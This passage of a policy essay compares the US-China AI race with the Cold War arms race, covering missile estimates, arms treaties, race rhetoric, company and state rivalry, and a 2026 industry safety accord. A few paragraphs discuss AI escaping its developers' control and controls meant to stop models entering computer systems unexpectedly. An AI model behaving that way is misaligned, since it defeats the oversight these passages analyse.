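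There was no solid evidence for the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force analysts kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

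By 1960 the US intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers in mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In September 1961, a joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reduced the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought there were about 50. The United States had been ahead all along, and two years later the agencies concluded in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers at a single site.

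Several things pushed up estimates of the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union was very secretive, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1959 that it was mass-producing ICBMs. The Air Force wanted more missiles and made the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest, but even those were too high. It was also very hard to prove that missiles did not exist. By mid-1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests, far too few for a weapon that was nearly ready, but analysts could always suppose they had missed something. Air Force officers briefed colleagues on missiles supposedly hidden in barns and monasteries.

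Satellites settled the question. The first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but they can't show what model is being trained inside, so a similar mistake about AI could last longer.

### From SALT to the end of New START

Satellites also made it easier to limit weapons, because each side could check the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. In May 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The agreements froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads, and their arsenals kept growing. An AI treaty that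 limited chips but not improvements in algorithms would have the same weakness.

Real cuts came later, with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules and provided for on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants international limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that SALT prepared the way for these reductions and shows that even bitter rivals can cooperate when survival is at stake. The group's aims give it a reason to prefer that reading, but the treaties did work for decades even though the two governments were not friends.

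They did not last. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the Russian,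 Chinese and American leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this statement of intent does not limit any weapons.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together, argues from this history that such a deal would eventually collapse too. It concludes that the two countries should plan to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. The slow start of arms control may be a greater worry. The superpowers built thousands of warheads before they agreed on any limits and survived, but countries racing toward a superintelligence might not have 26 years to reach a deal.

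### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

An arms race has no finish line, as Smith notes, but it can have a plateau. Once a country is sure that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, more warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still became a superpower, but coming second by even four months could be disastrous if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent dominance.

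The closest Cold War parallel to such a finish line is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Several US generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence helped keep the peace, because American officials thought they were much further ahead than they were. Better information might therefore have started a war in the 1940s, although it later ended the missile gap scare. Governments that could see exactly how close a rival was to superintelligence might likewise be tempted to sabotage its data centres.

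The competitors also differ. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and would keep building it for their customers even if the rival country gave up. Two presidents could agree to dismantle warheads their governments owned, but to limit AI they would also have to control companies at home.

AI is also harder to count than warheads, which are physical objects. A spy who steals a warhead's design still needs uranium and factories. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed secrets to Moscow, but in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to separate uranium on a large scale. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and can copy it onto any suitable chips. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, so proposals for verification concentrate on them. But unlike uranium, the same chips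 can become more dangerous every year as algorithms improve.

Most AI has peaceful uses, as does nuclear energy. In 1946, planners hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could turn into a bomb, but this turned out to be technically impossible. General-purpose AI models present a similar problem on a larger scale, because businesses across the economy already depend on them. Banning these models would cost far more than banning atomic energy would have in 1946, when there were no nuclear power stations to close.

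The greatest difference is that AI might escape its maker's control. Nuclear weapons can cause accidents, but they have no goals of their own, and a larger arsenal isn't more likely to turn against its owner. If a misaligned superintelligence would destroy both winner and loser, each side has a reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't. In Richardson's terms, this fear would increase restraint. Raising restraint from 1 to 3 in the runaway example would make the arms settle at 10. But both sides would have to believe in the danger, and there has been no AI event comparable to Hiroshima to convince them.

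### How much of the analogy survives

James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, wants to drop the phrase "AI arms race". He argues that AI is a software tool that companies develop mainly for profit, and that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" although the internet changed the world. Countries could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead, but nobody agrees on how to measure a lead in AI or how such a lead becomes national power. Lewis expects the country that adapts best to new technology to gain economically, but not to rule mankind.

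Much of Lewis's argument is right, particularly about companies, but he makes the Cold War sound simpler than it was. Counting missiles became easy only once there were satellites, and before then US government agencies' estimates differed by a factor of four. Lewis also says that neither country can deny AI to the other, because a rival can combine weaker chips or improve its software. Astral Codex Ten considers the chip supply easy to control, since only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. The two views are compatible, because the two countries could track nearly all the chips together even if neither could cut off the other alone.

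The best case for the analogy is about how rivals behave, so it doesn't require AI to be a weapon. A government that can't see a rival's progress may fear falling behind and plan for the worst, and officials or companies that want money for their own projects have a reason to encourage that fear. Neither side can then safely stop unless it can check that the other has stopped too. All of this happened in the Cold War, and none of it depended on how nuclear weapons work. The analogy is therefore a better guide to how governments might misjudge each other than to what winning would bring or how long they have to negotiate.

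### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, offers a different comparison. It had a definite finish line, and the Americans thought they were racing Germany. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that the German programme did not get far. In 1942, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and in November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. In August, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, whose programme had hardly progressed either.

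People who doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence can take the Manhattan Project as a warning against racing a rival that isn't competing. But starting the project wasn't necessarily a mistake. In 1941, nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and wrongly dismissing the possibility could have meant losing the war. The US government in Katzke and Futerman's example follows the same reasoning when it builds a superintelligence because it considers a Chinese one more likely than losing control of its own. If better information about China made a Chinese superintelligence look unlikely enough, the US should wait.

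The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Chinese companies are plainly building advanced systems. But outsiders can't easily tell whether those companies or their government are trying to reach superintelligence first, since intentions are harder to observe than missile silos. Even good intelligence may come too late to matter. By the time the Allies knew there was no German bomb, the American project had factories and staff and was hard to stop, and military planners had another enemy in mind.

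## Does calling it a race help to cause one?

A government that wrongly believes a rival is racing may start a race. Critics say the United States is making this mistake with China, and they tend to conflate three claims: that there is no race, that there is one but the two countries could avoid it, and that talking about a race makes it worse.

The claim that there is no race can mean two things. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that competition over AI has no finish line, because rivals copy each advance so quickly that being ahead brings only small, temporary rewards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, accept that the United States and China are rivals but say China isn't trying to reach AGI first. If Beijing started trying to, the second claim would become false, but the first could still be true.

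Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race is avoidable. They think China isn't racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. According to the LessWrong post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing more often say that China would race whatever the United States did.

The claim about talk doesn't depend on whether a finish line exists. It is enough for both sides to believe in one.

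### From China's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials the same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

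In an early academic warning, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they also thought the language reflected real changes, including China's new goals and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers.

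The language then spread through the US government. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States "must win" the AI competition. The following year, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In 2024 another commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

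Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 23 July his administration released an action plan titled "Winning the Race", which contains more than 90 federal policy actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

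Many of those who promoted the idea of a race also had something to gain from it. The table gives examples from Transformer.

| Who | What they said | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2018 | Restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese companies | Lighter regulation |
| Palantir and Scale AI | America must dominate AI or integrate it into warfare fastest | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI |
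| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American-led AI must prevail over Chinese autocratic AI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter limits on chip exports |
| Nvidia, a chip designer | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser limits on chip exports |

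Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the contest with China but argue for opposite policies, so agreeing that there is a race settles very little about how to win it. People who benefit from talk of a race also aren't necessarily insincere or wrong. Palantir sells to armed forces and would have sought contracts anyway, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates believe what they say.

The critics have connections too. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 warning and the Wire China article. These sources are therefore less independent than their number suggests. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for work at two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. If anything, that gave Transformer a reason to leave the think tanks out of the article.

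### How a belief could make itself true

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop between the two countries. With the loosening of safeguards added, it has four steps:

1. American officials come to believe that China is racing for AGI and that the winner will dominate the loser.
2. They loosen safeguards at home so that their companies can move faster, and they restrict China's access to chips.
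3. Chinese leaders see a rival trying to dominate them, so they spend more on AI and become less willing to slow down for safety.
4. American officials take China's response as proof that they were right.

Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. This is a version of the security dilemma, except that a mistaken belief can set it off before either side has built anything threatening.

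In a stag hunt, talk alone could lead a country to race. In the earlier example, where joint restraint was worth 3, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If alarming speeches lower that estimate from 60% to 40%, the state will race, even though the rival has done nothing new. Talk can also make winning alone seem more valuable. If officials come to think it is worth 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma and will race however much they trust the other side. But if the game was a prisoner's dilemma from the start, both sides would have raced without the speeches.

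Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) adds that officials needn't agree about superintelligence for this to happen. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he expects some people to push their country toward AGI because they think it would bring a lasting advantage over all other countries. He expects others to see this as fantasy but support some of the same measures because AI is a strategically important technology. He thinks this disagreement is dangerous, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed greatly about how destructive the weapons were.

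### What the evidence supports

American officials cite the race when they argue against safeguards. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that officials and companies in both America and China use national security to argue against safeguards, and calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice".

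It is much harder to show that the idea of a race changed anyone's decision. Companies lobbied against regulation long before they mentioned China, and an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have cut it anyway. Rendall and colleagues also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government mainly concerned with beating China to AGI would be unlikely to do that. Some officials may be using the race mainly to justify decisions they want to make for other reasons.

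The closest thing to a direct test is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019. Some respondents read a news article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. A third group read a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity. The call to stay ahead had little effect on opinions. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%, but Hawking's had no such effect. The experiment tested three messages on two policy questions, so its one clear result could be partly luck.

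The experiment also can't show the effect of the word "race", because the researchers told every respondent that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning. It does suggest that the public doesn't see competing and cooperating as mutually exclusive. Respondents on average weakly favoured both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

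Later polls are consistent with this. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Voters seem to want the US to lead, but not if that requires weaker safeguards. If race talk does loosen safeguards, it must do so mainly through officials and lobbyists, whom none of these surveys tested.

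The argument is weakest on China's reaction. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Werner presents both as retaliation, but the export controls they responded to would have hurt Chinese companies even if no American had mentioned a race. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade.

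One report suggests that the wording itself has done harm. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan "Winning the Race" came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were calling for safety measures. This is how the third step would work, but the evidence is one person's remark, reported second-hand.

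Chinese policy documents, however, show little sign of a race. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for AI governance that called for global solidarity. China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and in the five-year plan published in March 2026 China promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Critics cite such documents to show that China isn't racing. The documents are equally good evidence that nearly nine years of American race talk haven't yet pushed China's public policy into a race. That talk could still help to cause one, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. But so far the evidence supports the critics' first claim, that China isn't racing, better than their third, that calling it a race helps to cause one.

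DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, comes closest to showing that calling AI a race helps to cause one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If they spurred R1, an American measure against China helped produce the model that officials then cited as evidence of a race. Arbel and Tokson give a simpler explanation. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months earlier, and competitors copied the method once they saw that it worked, as ordinary commercial rivals would have done.

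### The reply: the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it

The argument that the United States should stay ahead doesn't depend on China racing today. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI later. If it did, it would probably be reacting to what AI could do and to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were visibly spending on data centres. Gentler speeches in Washington wouldn't hide either of these. If the United States had eased off because China looked uninterested, it might then have lost months it couldn't recover.

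Aschenbrenner argues that a lead also helps make AI safe. The leading country can use part of its lead to spend extra time on alignment, and can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei made a related proposal in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they moved toward democracy. On this view, a country that denies the rivalry risks both its power and everyone's safety.

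Some of the critics' evidence supports the reply. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used the accounts to train their own models on its models' output. Companies that do this want to catch up, whatever American officials say, though the Chinese government may not share that aim. People can also regret the race and still think it exists. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

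Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lot going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while America pulled ahead. Then either China would have to accept American terms, or America would have to defeat it with losses Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

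The language matters most for that last condition, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Someone who believes in the rivalry can still favor this, as Amodei did when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. But Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After telling voters that, a president will find it hard to give up six months of an eight-month lead, even if his own experts ask him to.

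The reply therefore supports protecting the lead better than it supports talking about dominance. The United States could guard its models against theft and limit chip exports without announcing that it means to dominate the world in AI. It would lose no chips or researchers by dropping the slogan, and doing so might help the people in Beijing who argue for caution. But it wouldn't remove China's main grievance, which is the export controls.

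## Who is racing: companies, states or both?

Talk of an AI race between America and China merges two contests, one between companies and one between governments. Critics object that this treats each country as a single player with a single plan, a mistake people make more easily about a foreign country than about their own.

The claim that China is getting around American limits on chips covers three different activities. Smugglers bring in banned chips, Chinese companies buy weaker ones that Nvidia designs to stay within the limits, and the Chinese government subsidises domestic chipmakers. Only the subsidies are government policy, and sales of the weaker chips make money for Nvidia, an American company.

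### The two contests compared

| | Company competition | State rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | Customers, capital, staff and technical leadership | Power and security |
| **Time scale** | Months to a few years | Years to decades |
| **Tools** | New products, prices, hiring, lobbying, copying rivals' methods | Export controls, subsidies, military contracts, spying |
| **Who could end it** | A government, for the companies under its law | Only the rival governments, by restraint or agreement |

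The time scales of corporate and state competition can converge. According to Transformer, many people in US policy circles came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. Anyone who believes all three will treat a company's next model as a matter of national security.

The last row of the table matters most for policy. Congress could require every developer in the United States to pass the same safety test before releasing a model, and no American company would lose ground to another by complying. Companies can't easily arrange this themselves, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break competition law. A national law can also apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the country, but it can't control what they train at home or supply to their own army. Limiting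 those activities requires governments to hold back or reach an agreement, though companies such as Google and OpenAI would still compete for sales.

### Four combinations

Either contest can be strong while the other is weak, which gives four combinations. Each has a scenario to match.

| | Strong state rivalry | Weak state rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong company competition** | *AI 2027* before its branch point | *AI 2040*, in which companies compete under a joint US-Chinese regime |
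| **Weak company competition** | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, once the American companies have merged | A single international project |

The international project resembles the body that Oppenheimer's group wanted to run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The merged companies in *AI 2027* do not fit well into a simple division between race and cooperation, because they have stopped competing with each other but their government still has a rival.

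One government can merge or restrain its own companies, but weakening rivalry between states takes at least two governments. Reducing competition between companies can also intensify rivalry between states. If the US government put all the country's best researchers and chips into one project, China might see it as a new Manhattan Project and speed up its own work.

The two-team formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. A follower limits the leader's safety to *D*/*e*, where *D* is the gap between the two teams and *e* is the follower's enmity. If there are several followers, each sets its own limit, and the lowest one applies.

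Suppose the leading American company has an American rival 0.1 behind in capability with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.2 and the Chinese rival to 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If the two American companies merge into one no more capable than the leader was, safety rises to 0.5. An agreement that halved the Chinese company's enmity would then allow full safety. Without the merger, the same agreement would leave safety at 0.2, because the American rival would still limit it.

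But if the Chinese company were only 0.08 behind, it would limit safety to 0.1, and a merger in America wouldn't help. So it matters whether the leader's closest rival is at home or abroad. The leading developers trade places on performance rankings about once a month, according to Arbel and Tokson. At a congressional hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that people used to consider China's frontier AI about seven months behind, so the estimate may be out of date. If the gap is still near that size, American companies face more pressure from each other than from China, and a domestic law could make them a good deal safer before China became the main obstacle.

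### Does anyone have to win?

At the same hearing, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch said that whoever had the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win the 21st century. The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply in the online journal Lawfare that no AI race has to be won regardless of the consequences. They think an American lead is worth having, but no more so than a lead in other important industries. They want regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as they already do for drugs, cars and power stations, even though foreign companies make those too.

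Part of their case concerns companies. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's, and Meta reportedly assigned teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Customers can also switch easily between models, so an early lead doesn't lock them in as it can on a social network.

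Arbel and Tokson argue that a state's military lead would last only if the state used it to conquer its rival, permanently disable the rival's research or threaten the rival into submission. They think politicians who want this should say so instead of talking about winning a race. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, access to the models and researchers who change jobs.

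The argument is more convincing about companies than about states. A six-month lead could decide a war that began during those months, even if it would be nearly worthless to a government otherwise. Arbel and Tokson also have to assume that self-improving AI won't pull far ahead of its rivals, because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. If they are wrong, a small lead could become permanent, and the race would have the finish line they say it lacks. Even then, they say, racing to build a superintelligence before anyone can align it would be reckless.

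### The race as an argument against antitrust

If companies and countries are running the same race, breaking up an American company seems to help China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, disputed this in *US-China AI Race* (2023). Its best-known example of this argument comes from the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), took to a congressional hearing in 2018. A photographer captured the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of competition bills would endanger national security, partly because the limits on mergers wouldn't apply to foreign companies. Twelve former defence officials made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology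 companies.

Those ties don't make the officials wrong. AI Now's better evidence is that Beijing was toughening competition enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent at the time. If national strength depended on leaving the biggest companies alone, this enforcement would have weakened China. The Biden administration also rejected the lobbyists' reasoning in 2021, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

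But competition that helps the economy may also make AI less safe. In most of the formal models described earlier, developers are less cautious when there are more of them, so splitting a frontier company in two could increase the danger even if it made America richer. AI Now worries about the power that a few companies gain over everyone else, which those models leave out. A safety rule that applied to every developer would avoid some of this conflict, because it could limit corner-cutting without reducing the number of companies.

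### Have the two contests merged?

The AI Now Institute (2025) argues that they increasingly have. In what it calls "AI arms race 2.0", the US government supports leading companies with investment, subsidies and export controls as well as light regulation. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) likewise attributes the data centre boom to political decisions about subsidies, taxes and infrastructure, and not to the market alone. There are four main reasons to think that companies and states now run together:

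- **Export controls.** American policy aims to slow Chinese companies' work on advanced models, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts it, so a government is intervening directly in a contest between companies.
- **Military work.** Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security in November 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.
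- **Stolen and copied models.** A company with poor security could lose its best model to a foreign government. Arbel and Tokson report at least one known breach of a major AI company, and they consider private data centres easier targets than classified nuclear sites.
- **Chinese state direction.** Some observers think Beijing used the threat of competition enforcement to bring Alibaba and Tencent into line with its industrial policy.

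Companies and states often want different things, though, so they aren't a single team. Nvidia lost a huge market because of export controls. It responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should build its own AI, which would let Nvidia sell chips to many more governments. Google reversed its policy on weapons despite protests from its staff.

The evidence about China is thinner. It is unclear whether the government was involved in the copying that Anthropic reported, and American companies learn from their rivals too. Beijing's treatment of Alibaba and Tencent suggests that it can force companies to obey. That doesn't mean it has ordered any of them to race for AGI, and its best-known intervention restrained them.

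Rivalry with China seems to have led Washington to weaken a rule for American companies. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to let the government check their most advanced models for security risks before release. The review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). However, Politico described the shorter period as a victory for the industry, which had its own reasons to want it.

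The order also left companies free to refuse. How far the contests have merged depends largely on how quickly a government could take control of its companies' researchers, models and chips and use them for its own ends. A government that needs a company's permission to examine a model doesn't yet control that company. State rivalry now affects which chips companies can buy, which customers they can serve and how strictly their governments regulate them, but companies still have their own reasons to compete with each other.

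### Rivals sign the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several rival companies accepted a common set of safety rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though no treaty or law required them to. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of every kind. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before the companies' next meeting with Trump, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

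Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the self-policing accord. These rivals agreed within days, while the superpowers took 26 years to sign their first limits on nuclear arms, but the companies agreed to much less. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes promises of strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports.

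None of these promises requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace that month, signed the Accord but described it as only "a start".

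The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. The controls should check models' alignment in critical areas and prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

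Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A security official is therefore overseeing promises that companies made about their own products, which is further evidence that the two contests overlap.

### What voluntary terms cannot do

The Accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Whether that is enough depends on which game the companies are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma set out at the start, a company that breaks a joint promise gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If an auditor catches it with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, the penalty deters cheating only if *q* × *F* is greater than 1. If the auditor catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be above 2. With no penalty, even an auditor who catches every cheat would not deter them.

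In a stag hunt, audits can work without fines, because each company only needs a reason to trust its rivals. Companies also face informal penalties, such as lost customers or a Congress more willing to pass strict laws. But these have to outweigh very large rewards. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Voluntary terms also can't bind a company that doesn't accept them. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the Accord, but that neither company signed. The signatories also write their own internal standards, which may differ, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

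Audit quality is another weakness. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules for auditors, so that those who do the job properly don't lose work to those who don't. Established auditors would benefit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, because lenient auditors have an advantage if companies can choose and pay their own.

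The Accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that relying on voluntary commitments indefinitely could produce a decade of unenforceable promises. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made clear on the day of the signing that the administration prefers working with companies to regulating them. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, have drafted a stricter alternative, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to EY (2026), it would require outside audits and incident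 reports from frontier developers and protect whistleblowers.

A law like that could cover Microsoft and Amazon and punish a company that hid a dangerous model. It couldn't make DeepSeek hire an auditor, and it couldn't stop the Chinese army from using an unsafe system. The US government would have to negotiate with China to get those commitments, and would probably have to accept limits on its own military systems in return.

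## Is the race to build the best AI or to put AI to use?

What China would want from such a negotiation depends on its goal. It may want to build the most capable AI system, or to have an economy and an army that use AI well, even if somebody else built the best model.

A government that wants to build the best AI system has reason to guard its research, keep its chips at home and give both to a few companies. It may also believe the race has a finish line, a system powerful enough to bring lasting dominance. If its goal is wide use instead, it gains when models are cheap, when millions of people know how to work with them, and when a small manufacturer can adapt one to its own machines. Secrecy hinders this kind of adoption, which has no finish line.

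The two contests also lead to different futures. If having the best system determines the outcome, a few months can matter more than the following fifty years, and slowing down is very risky. If wide use determines it, countries gain or lose ground over decades, and a pause in building bigger models would do a country little harm as long as its businesses still had plenty to learn about the models they already had.

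### How general-purpose technologies shift power

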